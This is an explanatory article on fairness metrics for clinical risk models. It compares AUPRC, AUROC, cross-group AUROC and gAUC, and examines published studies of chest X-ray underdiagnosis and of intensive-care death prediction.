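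### Does choosing models by AUPRC favour the group with more disease?

If AUPRC depends mostly on the top of the ranking, the groups with the most patients there will influence it most. McDermott and colleagues' Theorem 3 considers two groups with different disease prevalence and a model that is perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability that the correction that would raise AUPRC most involves only patients in the higher-prevalence group approaches 1.

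The proof relies on calibration limiting how many patients can have high scores. In a group with 1% prevalence, at most 2% of patients can have a risk score of 50% or more, because at least half of the patients with such scores must be sick. At 0.1% prevalence, the limit is 0.2%. The top of the ranking therefore fills with patients from the higher-prevalence group, and correcting ranking errors there adds the most to AUPRC.

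This is weaker evidence against AUPRC than it may seem. When prevalence in a group is close to zero, the group has almost no sick patients to misrank, and almost all its scores are close to zero. Nearly every remaining mistake is in the other group, so a developer using AUROC would also correct mistakes there. The theorem doesn't show what happens at realistic prevalences, or when the model is poorly calibrated. McDermott and colleagues name the calibration requirement as one of its largest limitations.

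They simulated the more realistic case of two equal-sized groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, both starting with an AUROC of about 0.85. In one procedure, they corrected 50 adjacent mistakes one at a time, picking each at random to imitate a developer who optimises AUROC, or picking the one with the highest score to imitate a developer who optimises AUPRC. In another, they repeatedly generated a few random reshufflings, each moving patients by at most three places, and kept the one with the best AUROC or AUPRC.

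Under both procedures, choosing by AUPRC widened the AUROC gap between the groups, favoring the group with more disease. With reshuffling, AUROC fell in the group with less disease. When the researchers chose by AUROC, it rose in both groups together.

The reshuffling result is more informative, because the other procedure builds in the assumption that AUPRC gains most from correcting the highest-scoring mistake. But the reshuffling experiment had only 100 patients per group, so a group with 1% prevalence has about one sick patient, whose position in the ranking alone determines the group's AUROC. McDermott and colleagues repeated the simulation on 20 random datasets, which reduces the noise, but such a group still doesn't resemble a real test set.

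They also ran an experiment on four real datasets, comparing sexes and races in each. They trained boosted decision trees with many settings, giving different weights to the higher-prevalence group so that some models would favour it and others wouldn't. For each model they recorded overall AUROC and AUPRC on validation data, and the AUROC gap on test data, which is the higher-prevalence group's AUROC minus the lower-prevalence group's. If AUPRC favours the higher-prevalence group, the gap should correlate more strongly with overall AUPRC than with overall AUROC.

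Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the gap correlated more strongly with AUPRC than with AUROC where prevalence differed more. Across the eight comparisons, this effect grew with the difference in prevalence (Spearman rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002).

Eight comparisons from four datasets are a small sample, and the two comparisons within each dataset aren't independent. Only one dataset is clinical, and its task was to predict death in intensive care. The prevalence of death was 12.5% and 11.9% for the two sexes, and 13.9% and 9.3% for the two racial groups. The largest prevalence ratio between groups, 2.8, came from income data. The experiment also measured how model rankings correlate, so it doesn't show how many more sick patients a hospital would miss if it chose a model by AUPRC. The concern is plausible, but how much it matters in clinical practice is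 unknown.

### Comparing AUPRC between groups

A more certain problem arises when researchers calculate AUPRC separately in each group and subtract. Precision depends on prevalence:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose two groups both have the score distributions of group A in the earlier example, but 5% of patients are sick in one group and 20% in the other. Both groups have a sensitivity of 69% and a false positive rate of 16% at a threshold of 1.0. Among 1,000 patients in the 5% group, the model flags about 35 sick and 151 healthy patients, so precision is 19%. Among 1,000 in the 20% group, it flags about 138 sick and 127 healthy patients, so precision is 52%.

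Precision differs between the groups at every threshold, so AUPRC differs too. It is 0.335 in the group with 5% prevalence and 0.639 in the group with 20%, a gap of 0.30, even though the model satisfies equalized odds exactly. The gap comes from the difference in prevalence and doesn't show that the model ranks one group's patients worse. A clinician who acts on a flag should still know that its precision depends on the group.

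Other simulations also show AUPRC changing with prevalence while AUROC stays the same. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model has an AUROC of 0.934 in two cohorts, but its AUPRC is 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%. In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), the ROC curves coincide at prevalences of 50% and 1%, while the precision-recall curves differ. Richardson and colleagues simulated three models of different quality 1,000 times at each of three prevalences. Each model's median AUROC stayed constant across prevalences, but the AUPRC changed drastically.

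An obvious remedy is to adjust for chance. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) divides AUPRC by the prevalence of each complication to obtain an "enrichment ratio", which expresses how much better the model does than random scores. Richardson and colleagues tried dividing by prevalence, subtracting it, and rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. None of these removed the effect, because how much AUPRC changes with prevalence depends on the model itself. In the example, the adjustments don't even agree on which group does better:

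| | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| AUPRC | 0.335 | 0.639 |
| AUPRC minus prevalence | 0.285 | 0.439 |
| AUPRC divided by prevalence | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Area under the precision-recall-gain curve | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The last row is a more sophisticated correction. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, argue that a measure is suitable for comparing groups only if it is largely independent of prevalence. They use AUROC by default and the area under the precision-recall-gain curve when the outcome is rare. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for analysing a model's performance in subgroups, likewise warn against comparing AUPRC between groups and offer the gain version instead. It replaces both precision and sensitivity by

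$$\text{gain}(x) = \frac{x - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,x}.$$

This works well for precision, because the gain simplifies to 1 minus the ratio of the false positive rate to sensitivity, which doesn't depend on prevalence. It works poorly for sensitivity, because that gain does depend on prevalence. A sensitivity of 50% becomes a gain of 0.95 when prevalence is 5% but 0.75 when it is 20%, so the area covers different parts of the ranking in the two groups. That is why the example still shows a gap, though it is smaller and now favours the group with less disease.

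### A chest X-ray study that uses the AUPRC gap

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) shows how this affects a real fairness analysis. Its models detect four conditions on chest X-rays, and it measures fairness as the absolute difference in AUPRC between two groups, or the largest such difference among three. Before the researchers tried to reduce bias, the gap averaged 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race. They took this as evidence that the models performed unequally across groups, especially by race.

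But prevalence also differed between the groups. An enlarged heart appeared in 18.3% of images of Black patients, 12.9% of images of Asian patients and 11.5% of images of white patients. Averaged over the four conditions, prevalence differed by about 0.5 percentage points between the sexes, 6.1 between the age groups and 5.5 between the races with the highest and lowest values. The AUPRC gap was smallest between the sexes, where prevalence hardly differed, so differences in prevalence probably account for part of the other two gaps.

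Prevalence doesn't obviously explain why the gap for race was twice the gap for age. The model may have ranked patients less accurately within some racial groups. Noise could also have contributed, because Black patients made up only 7% of the data and the race gap was the largest of three differences, which tends to exceed a single difference like the age gap. The AUPRC gap alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

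The researchers also tuned their models by choosing the settings that gave the highest overall AUPRC after subtracting the gaps for sex, age and race. This score can penalise a model for a difference in prevalence between groups. It can also improve when a model ranks patients less accurately in the group with the higher AUPRC, if the gaps shrink by more than overall AUPRC falls.

For one example, the same study reports error rates, which are easier to interpret. For fluid around the lungs in women, the model missed 15.9% of cases in white patients, 15.4% in Black patients and 13.6% in Asian patients. After mitigation, the rates were 14.9%, 14.3% and 13.9%, so the largest difference fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The paper also states that the thresholds ensured a sensitivity above 95%, which doesn't fit these results because it would mean miss rates below 5%. Before mitigation,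 the miss rates for white and Black patients differed by only 0.5 percentage points. In the dataset as a whole, this condition appeared in 40.0% of white patients' images and 33.3% of Black patients', a difference large enough to produce an AUPRC gap even if the groups' error rates were identical.

### What a difference in AUPRC can reveal

When two groups have the same prevalence, AUPRC can reveal a difference that AUROC misses. In the earlier example, AUROC is 0.856 for both younger and older patients, but the scores of sick older patients vary more. If prevalence is 10% in each group, AUPRC is 0.48 for the younger patients and 0.69 for the older ones. AUPRC is higher for the older group because its highest-scoring sick patients outrank almost every healthy patient.

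Even then, AUPRC doesn't show which group is worse off, because that depends on the threshold. The younger patients have the lower AUPRC, and the model misses more of them at a high threshold, but it misses more of the older patients at a low one.

Within a group, AUPRC depends only on the ranking of scores, as AUROC does, so a shift in that group's scores changes neither. AUPRC calculated on the pooled groups may not show which group the shift harms. If the groups have equal size and prevalence, the two shifted models from the earlier example have the same overall AUPRC, although one misses about three times as many of group B's sick patients as the other.

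AUROC and AUPRC can also disagree about which of two models is better for all patients together. *Block Diffusion for Longitudinal EHR* (Gupta, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that continue a patient's health record into the future. One generates events one at a time, and the other in blocks. Each model simulated 20 possible futures per patient, and the risk score was the share in which the patient died in hospital. The test set had 55,353 cases, with 1,135 deaths.

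| | One event at a time | In blocks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.844 | 0.883 |
| AUPRC | 0.306 | 0.204 |
| Deaths among the 100 highest scores | 74 | 47 |
| Deaths with a score of zero | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Survivors with a score above zero | 13.3% | 60.9% |

The block model's AUROC was 0.039 higher than that of the model that generates single events, and its AUPRC was 0.102 lower. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance. The single-event model gave a score of zero to nearly a quarter of the patients who died and to most survivors, and these ties lowered its AUROC. Its AUPRC was still higher because the patients it scored highly usually died. The block model gave nonzero scores to almost all the patients who died, but also to most survivors, and more survivors ranked near the top.

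If a specialist team could visit only 100 patients, the model with the lower AUROC would direct it to 27 more of the patients who died. If a hospital wanted to flag almost everyone who might die, the block model would be better, provided staff could cope with 61% of survivors also being flagged. The disagreement therefore shows which parts of the ranking each model handles well, but not how either performs across patient groups, for which Gupta and colleagues report no results. Either model could miss more deaths in one group than in another.

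### When AUPRC is the better choice

The hospital team with 100 visits illustrates the strongest argument for AUPRC. When false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring patients receive an intervention, errors near the top of the ranking matter most. The cancer study uses AUPRC for this reason, since a model can have a high AUROC but low precision among the patients it ranks highest. McDermott and colleagues accept the argument when false positives are far worse than false negatives and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Their example is choosing molecules for expensive drug experiments.

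Comparing two models' AUPRCs within the same group is also valid, because prevalence is the same for both. If one model has an AUPRC of 0.30 among Black patients and another has 0.40 among the same patients, prevalence can't explain the difference. Prevalence becomes a problem only when someone compares that 0.40 with a value from a group where the condition is more or less common.

Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC for comparisons at the top of the ranking, which includes only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below a limit such as 10%. In their simulations, it distinguished models that AUROC couldn't, and it stayed constant as prevalence changed. Van Calster and colleagues object that such limits have no basis in decision theory, because the threshold for a given false positive rate may not match the clinical consequences of the errors. Their objection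 applies to judging a model's clinical usefulness, but partial AUROC still seems better than AUPRC for finding out whether a model ranks two groups differently near the top.

### Is AUROC the better choice for equity?

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for sharing scarce resources fairly among groups, and for screening, where missed patients are the main concern. They reason that screening thresholds are low, so correcting ranking errors among the highest scores doesn't change who is missed. That is a good reason not to choose a screening model by AUPRC, but AUROC weights every part of the ranking equally, including parts that don't affect screening decisions.

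AUROC also isn't neutral between groups. It gives equal weight to every pair of a sick and a healthy patient, but a group with more sick patients contributes more of these pairs. If two groups of equal size have prevalences of 5% and 1%, about 41% of all pairs lie within the first group and 9% within the second. The same improvement in within-group AUROC therefore raises overall AUROC nearly five times as much if it occurs in the first group. Selecting models by overall AUROC can thus favour the group with more disease, though AUPRC may favour it more strongly.

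The larger difficulty is that AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model on chest X-rays and found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups for the label "No Finding". At a shared threshold, however, the false positive rate for that label differed significantly, so the model wrongly cleared sick patients more often in some groups. The ROC curves of Black and white patients were similar, but the threshold fell at different points on them.

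*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* reports the same pattern in treatment for opioid use disorder. AUROC was broadly similar across races, ethnicities and age groups, but sensitivity and false positive rates differed at the chosen threshold. The researchers then adjusted the thresholds to reduce those differences. In both studies, replacing AUPRC with AUROC would remove the gap caused by prevalence but would not detect these differences in error rates.

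## Do AUROC measures that compare patients across groups reveal more?

Cross-group AUROC can reveal that a model scores one group lower than another, which within-group AUROC can't. A simpler measure, gAUC, gives each group a single number, but the averaging loses much of the useful information in the cross-group comparison. Neither measure can distinguish a biased score from a correct one when groups differ in risk, and neither depends on the threshold a clinic uses.

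### Why within-group AUROC is a poor test

Within-group AUROC measures only how a model ranks a group's members relative to one another. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, point out that clinics usually apply the same threshold to every group. If a clinic treats everyone with a risk score of 10% or more, a woman's treatment depends on her score, not on her rank among women. They add that much of the literature overlooks this distinction or misreads within-group AUROC as a measure of how a model ranks a group's members relative to everyone else.

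Audits still rely on within-group AUROC. *KAISEN*, for example, calculates its AUROC gap only from pairs of patients in the same group, but it also compares sensitivity, false positive rates and calibration, which can reveal a shift in scores between groups.

The same problem arose outside medicine in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. When the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's error rates differed by race, the company behind it cited similar within-group AUROCs in its defence. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the COMPAS data, and its AUROC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). But when a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed,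 it ranked the defendant who didn't reoffend as safer 81% of the time.

### Cross-group AUROC

Kallus and Zhou call the cross-group AUROC "xAUC". xAUC(A,B) is the probability that a random sick patient from group A gets a higher risk score than a random healthy patient from group B. It is also the area under the curve that plots sensitivity in group A against the false positive rate in group B, with the same threshold applied to both groups at each point.

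In the earlier example, where group B's scores are shifted down, xAUC(A,B) is 0.921 and xAUC(B,A) is 0.760. If a high score leads to treatment, group B is at a disadvantage, because its sick patients rank below the other group's healthy patients more often than group A's sick patients do.

*Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that predict when an event will happen. It starts from the concordance index, the share of pairs in which the patient who has the event first also has the higher risk score. Splitting the pairs by group gives within-group and cross-group versions, as with AUROC.

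A standard survival model, trained on three US cohort studies to predict stroke over ten years, had a within-group concordance of 0.718 for Black patients and 0.754 for white patients. In pairs of one Black and one white patient, the model ranked the patient who had a stroke first as higher risk 83% of the time when that patient was Black, but only 62% of the time when that patient was white. The within-group values suggest that the model serves Black patients slightly worse, but in comparisons between the groups, white patients who had strokes were more likely to be ranked too low.

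### gAUC, gCI and the PREVENT equation

Cross-group measures multiply quickly. Three groups have nine within-group and cross-group values, and four have 16. Wang and colleagues therefore propose one number per group, calculated from every pair with at least one member in that group:

$$\text{gAUC}(A) = P(\text{sick patient scores higher} \mid \text{at least one of the two is from A}).$$

The group-level concordance index, gCI, does the same for the order in which patients have the event.

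They tested both on PREVENT, a set of heart-risk equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* as a model for adults aged 30 to 79 that has separate equations for women and men and doesn't use race. The test set had 166,088 patients from US health records. Over an average of 7.1 years, 2,934 of them (1.8%) developed atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which narrows the arteries and can cause heart attacks and strokes.

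| | Within-group AUROC | gAUC | Within-group concordance | gCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

Within-group AUROC differs by 0.004 between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients, but gAUC differs by 0.075. Among the three racial groups, the widest gap grows from 0.013 to 0.080. The gap between public and private insurance grows from 0.104 in within-group concordance to 0.186 in gCI, and the value for privately insured patients rises from 0.787 to 0.816. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new measures reveal differences that within-group measures do not.

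The two new measures contradict each other. According to gAUC, PREVENT ranks Asian patients less accurately than Black or white patients, but according to gCI it ranks them more accurately. For publicly insured patients, gAUC is far above the within-group value, but gCI is below it. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and don't explain the conflict.

### Why might gAUC and gCI disagree?

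One possible explanation is that the two measures use different pairs. gAUC uses every pair in which one patient developed the disease and the other didn't. gCI drops such a pair if the healthy patient's follow-up ended before the other patient fell ill, because the healthy patient might have fallen ill first. It also adds pairs in which both patients fell ill, but this test set has fewer than one of these for every 100 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient.

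The dropped pairs could matter if follow-up differed between groups. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that incomplete follow-up can bias cross-group concordance, and they correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that were less likely to remain observable. The gCI formula has no such correction.

But dropped pairs are unlikely to explain a conflict this large. If patients fall ill at a steady rate and follow-up is similar in every group, the mean of 7.1 years and standard deviation of 2.7 imply that gCI drops at most about 22% of pairs. Suppose PREVENT ranked every dropped pair involving public insurance correctly. Then gAUC would be

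$$0.78 \times 0.630 + 0.22 \times 1 = 0.711,$$

still well short of 0.825. To reach that value, gCI would have to drop more than half of the pairs. For Asian patients, PREVENT would have to rank only about a quarter of the dropped pairs correctly, which is much worse than chance. The within-group values also count against this explanation, because the AUROC and concordance versions never differ by more than 0.016.

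Chance is also unlikely to explain the 0.13 difference between Asian patients' gCI and gAUC. If these patients fell ill at the overall rate, about 276 of them did, which gives their gAUC a standard error of roughly 0.02.

A calculation error would fit the numbers better. In all six groups, gAUC and gCI lie on opposite sides of the within-group values. This would happen if the gAUC calculation had used only pairs whose sick patient belongs to the group, and the gCI calculation had used only pairs whose healthy or later-affected patient belongs to it.

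If a group has a within-group AUROC of 0.78 and normally distributed scores that are all 0.3 standard deviations lower than everyone else's, its sick patients outrank other groups' healthy patients 71% of the time, and other groups' sick patients outrank its healthy ones 84% of the time. These figures almost exactly match the gAUC and gCI values for Asian and Hispanic patients. If the group made up a tenth of patients and had the same prevalence as the rest, a gAUC that included both comparisons would be about 0.775, close to the within-group value.

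The pattern is reversed for public insurance. In the US, it covers most people over 65, who tend to have high risk scores. Sick patients with public insurance would easily outrank healthy patients with other insurance, but healthy patients with public insurance would also often outrank sick patients with other insurance.

If this explanation is right, the published values aren't gAUC and gCI as Wang and colleagues define them. The apparent conflict would then mean only that PREVENT gives lower scores to Asian and Hispanic patients and higher scores to patients with public insurance. The evidence is circumstantial, but other researchers can check the explanation using the code Wang and colleagues have released.

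### What a single number per group can hide

Even a correctly calculated gAUC can miss a shift in scores. In the shifted-score example with groups of equal size and prevalence, each group's gAUC is the average of its within-group AUROC and the two cross-group values:

$$\text{gAUC}(A) = \text{gAUC}(B) = \frac{0.856 + 0.921 + 0.760}{3} = 0.846.$$

With only two groups, every cross-group pair has one patient from each, so both groups' averages include the same pairs. The good and bad directions cancel for both groups.

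| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-group AUROC | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| gAUC | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Group's sick patients against the other group's healthy patients | 0.921 | 0.760 |
| Group's sick patients against all healthy patients | 0.888 | 0.808 |
| Sick patients missed at a threshold of 1.0 | 31% | 50% |

When the groups differ in size or prevalence, gAUC still doesn't show which group's sick patients the model misses more often. If group B makes up a tenth of patients, gAUC is 0.853 for A and 0.842 for B. The same small gap appears if the model scores group B 0.5 too high, so the gap doesn't identify the group with more missed cases. If the groups are the same size but prevalence is 10% in A and 20% in B, gAUC is 0.822 for A and 0.827 for B, slightly higher for the group whose sick patients the model misses more often. In both cases, the cross-group values are still 0.921 and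 0.760.

Researchers studying toxic online comments found a similar problem with an earlier measure, pinned AUC. It combines comments that mention a group with an equal number of randomly chosen comments, then calculates one AUROC for the mixture. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) removed half of the non-toxic comments containing the word "gay" from a test set. The classifier hadn't changed, but pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91 because the mixture now contained different proportions of each kind of pair.

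One recommendation is to calculate a separate AUROC for each kind of pair, as *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) does. One of its AUROCs compares a group's toxic comments with non-toxic background comments, and another compares the group's non-toxic comments with toxic background comments.

Kallus and Zhou offer a similar option for risk scores, with two values per group. One compares the group's sick patients with all healthy patients, and the other compares all sick patients with the group's healthy patients. Ten groups therefore need 20 values instead of the 100 in a full grid. In the shifted-score example, the first value is 0.888 for group A and 0.808 for group B, a gap that gAUC does not show. In the Framingham heart data, the first value was 0.785 for non-women and 0.756 for women. These paired values seem a better compromise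 than gAUC because they stay manageable with many groups and preserve the direction of the error.

### Real differences in risk

A cross-group gap can appear even when every score is correct. Suppose a model scores every patient at their true risk. In group A, patients become steadily more common as risk rises from 0 to 100%, and in group B they become steadily less common. Prevalence is then two thirds in A and one third in B. Within-group AUROC is 0.80 in both, but xAUC(A,B) is 0.95 and xAUC(B,A) is 0.50.

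The model does no better than chance at ranking sick patients from B above healthy patients from A because both sets had the same distribution of risk. Changing the scores to close the gap would make them less accurate as probabilities. Petersen and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a fair risk score need not have the same distribution among sick patients in every group.

Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when prevalence differs, treating an xAUC gap as unfair assumes that randomly chosen healthy people from each group should face similar risks of being misranked. Some people would accept that assumption, but it is a moral judgement and doesn't follow from the data.

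Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained models to predict death among 7,874 Minnesota residents aged 50 or over. The model that used sex as an input ranked the man as higher risk in 80% of pairs where he died before the woman, but ranked the woman as higher risk in only 43% of pairs where she died first. Without sex as an input, the figures were 64% and 63%, while within-group concordance hardly changed.

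With AUROC measures that compare patients across groups, a smaller gap counts as fairer. But women live longer than men on average, so a model that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk of death and underestimate men's. Shifting one group's scores to close the gap also improves cross-group ranking in only one direction, so it helps some patients and harms others.

### Thresholds still matter

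Cross-group AUROC, like ordinary AUROC, averages over thresholds. In the earlier example with younger and older patients, healthy patients have the same score distribution in both groups, so both cross-group AUROCs equal the within-group value of 0.856. None of the four AUROCs reflects that, at a high threshold, the model misses many more of the sick younger patients than of the sick older ones.

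*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* compares both within-group and cross-group AUROC. It defends measures without a threshold because hospitals use risk scores to prioritise patients and allocate resources, not to sort them into two fixed categories. That is a good reason to examine ranking across groups, especially if capacity changes from day to day. But if a programme fills 100 places by score, the hundredth patient's score becomes that day's threshold, and a sick patient just below it gets no place.

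The accuracy of PREVENT's predicted risks matters as well as their order. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, Hong and colleagues found that PREVENT ranked patients consistently well across subgroups but was less well calibrated in disadvantaged populations. They recommend that health systems check its calibration in each subgroup before using it, particularly if a fixed level of risk determines who gets treatment.

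## What have studies of clinical models found?

Some clinical models have similar AUROCs in two groups but miss twice the share of patients in one group as in the other. Other models have similar AUROCs and similar error rates in both groups. The widest error gaps tend to appear when the outcome is more common in one group and the model's inputs indicate which group a patient belongs to. Only a few studies support that pattern, and some of the gaps they report have other causes.

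### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

In an influential early study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public US datasets and on a combination of all three. The combined dataset had 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. Most labels name a disease, but one, "no finding", means the image shows none.

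If a hospital used such a model for triage, a sick patient with a "no finding" result would wait longer to see a clinician. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore defined the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for "no finding". They used one threshold for all patients, optimised over the whole population. Moroianu and colleagues later used the same measure of underdiagnosis.

The average AUROC was 0.834 on MIMIC-CXR (from Boston), 0.805 on CheXpert (from Stanford), 0.835 on ChestX-ray14 (from the US National Institutes of Health) and 0.859 on the combined data. Each figure is an average over 8 to 15 labels and five training runs, so it measures the model's overall performance rather than its performance on the "no finding" label.

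Only MIMIC-CXR included data on race and insurance. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

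Women and younger patients also had the highest rates on CheXpert and the combined data. On ChestX-ray14, the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. That result is less reliable because the test set had few patients over 80, and the hospital admits only people whose illnesses its doctors are studying.

Groups with more false "no finding" results had fewer false disease results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models selectively underdiagnosed these groups, since random noise would have raised both error rates. The pattern is evidence against noise, but any shift of one group's scores relative to the threshold also produces it, even when the shift correctly reflects a difference in prevalence.

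Some of the same groups did better on a different measure, the share of patients labelled "no finding" by the models who were actually ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. The researchers attribute this to differences in prevalence, as far fewer patients under 20 were sick.

### The dispute over dataset bias

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that this design can't show whether an algorithm underdiagnoses a group. One of their objections was that a single threshold should be expected to produce unequal error rates when prevalence differs between groups. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of white women and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15% of white women and 21% of Black women under 40.

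A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the image evidence separates healthy from sick women equally well in all four groups, with an AUROC of 0.856, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that the model gives every woman her true probability of having no disease, which requires it to pick up her age and race from the image. If the shared threshold wrongly clears 16% of sick white women over 40, the other rates follow:

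| | Share with "no finding" | Sick women wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| White, over 40 | 7% | 16% |
| Black, over 40 | 9% | 21% |
| White, under 40 | 15% | 33% |
| Black, under 40 | 21% | 44% |

A model with perfect calibration and equal AUROCs could therefore have a large underdiagnosis gap, especially between age groups. This means the results of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues can't rule out differences in prevalence as the cause of the gaps they found, although the calculation doesn't show that prevalence was the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to a wrongly cleared patient may be the same whatever the cause, but they argue that the remedy depends on it. Resampling, reweighting or different thresholds can correct for prevalence, while biased labels require experts to label the images again.

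Their other main objection is that the researchers split each dataset at random, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels. A model that has learned the bias could then look fair, while one that correctly detects disease missing from the labels could look unfair. The labels also contain errors. For "no finding" in CheXpert, the labeling software's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was only 0.76 when compared with radiologists. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that such software can misread negations and expressions of uncertainty in the reports.

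Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) raised a related problem in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. A confounding factor, such as age, is one that differs between groups and also affects the error rate. To avoid confounding by age, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare patients out of one comparison, because the programme mainly covers older people.

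Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to the criticism, part of which they had already conceded in their original paper. In it, they wrote that their labels came from clinical records and might contain the same bias as the models, and that nobody had tested the labelling software in different groups. They also expected other algorithms to show the same gaps, because the disparities probably originate in the data.

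The two sides disagree more about thresholds. Bernhardt and colleagues list recalibrated thresholds among the possible corrections. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that thresholds are hard to estimate for small groups, that the number of thresholds grows quickly as attributes are combined, and that racial categories have unclear boundaries. If two groups' ROC curves don't cross, equalising both error rates would also mean deliberately making the model worse for one group.

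The critics don't claim that the models were fair. Error rates measured against the recorded labels did differ between groups, but the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the models, the labels or the mix of patients.

### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* avoids some of the problems with labels. It tests CheXzero, which learned without disease labels from X-rays paired with their written reports. The main comparison used 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled, and three other radiologists read the same images.

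CheXzero's AUROC was 0.917 for an enlarged central chest area, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity, comparable to or better than the radiologists' performance. The researchers used separate validation data to choose the threshold that maximised Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate). At that threshold, CheXzero's gaps in false negative rate were larger than the radiologists' average gaps for all three conditions. These gaps were between women and men, the oldest and youngest adults, white and Black patients, and white men and Black women.

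The reported p-values, some below 10<sup>−200</sup>, are implausibly small for error rates from 666 images and overstate the certainty. The researchers drew 1,000 random resamples of the images to estimate uncertainty, and they seem to have treated these as independent observations in the test. The comparison would also be clearer if the model and the radiologists missed the same share of patients overall, because a low overall miss rate leaves little room for a gap between groups.

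Larger datasets showed gaps too. On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate for "no finding" was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On 39,053 images from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, CheXzero had an AUROC of at least 0.7 for 48 of the findings that appeared in more than 100 images. Its false negative rate differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of those 48 findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 points for 45.

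The largest age gap was 100 percentage points, for breathing tubes inserted through the neck. The model found every tube in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed such a tube, and if the patients' ages were distributed as in the whole dataset, about 14 of those images were of patients aged 18 to 40. Consistency across findings is stronger evidence than any single gap.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's internal representation of 480 X-rays to test whether it could be used to identify patients' demographic groups. The classifier's AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Radiologists guessed race only slightly better than chance. The classifier's results make the assumption behind the prevalence calculation more plausible, but they don't prove that CheXzero uses demographic information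 to detect disease.

Existing diagnostic methods can also be biased. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (2026) found that an algorithm largely worked well but underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups, while the original diagnostic measures had overdiagnosed children. Replacing those measures could change who is misdiagnosed without removing the inequality.

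### Deaths in intensive care

Studies of health records show more clearly how the threshold affects the result. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network on 17,883 stays and tested it on 4,400, of which 494 ended in death. They compared this baseline with four modified versions, using a 50% threshold for all of them.

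One modification was reweighting, which changes how much each patient counts during training. It kept accuracy and AUROC high and reduced false positives almost to zero. But median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell to about 0.15–0.45, compared with 0.70–0.96 for the baseline and the other versions. A hospital using the reweighted model at this threshold would miss, in every ethnic group, most of the patients who died.

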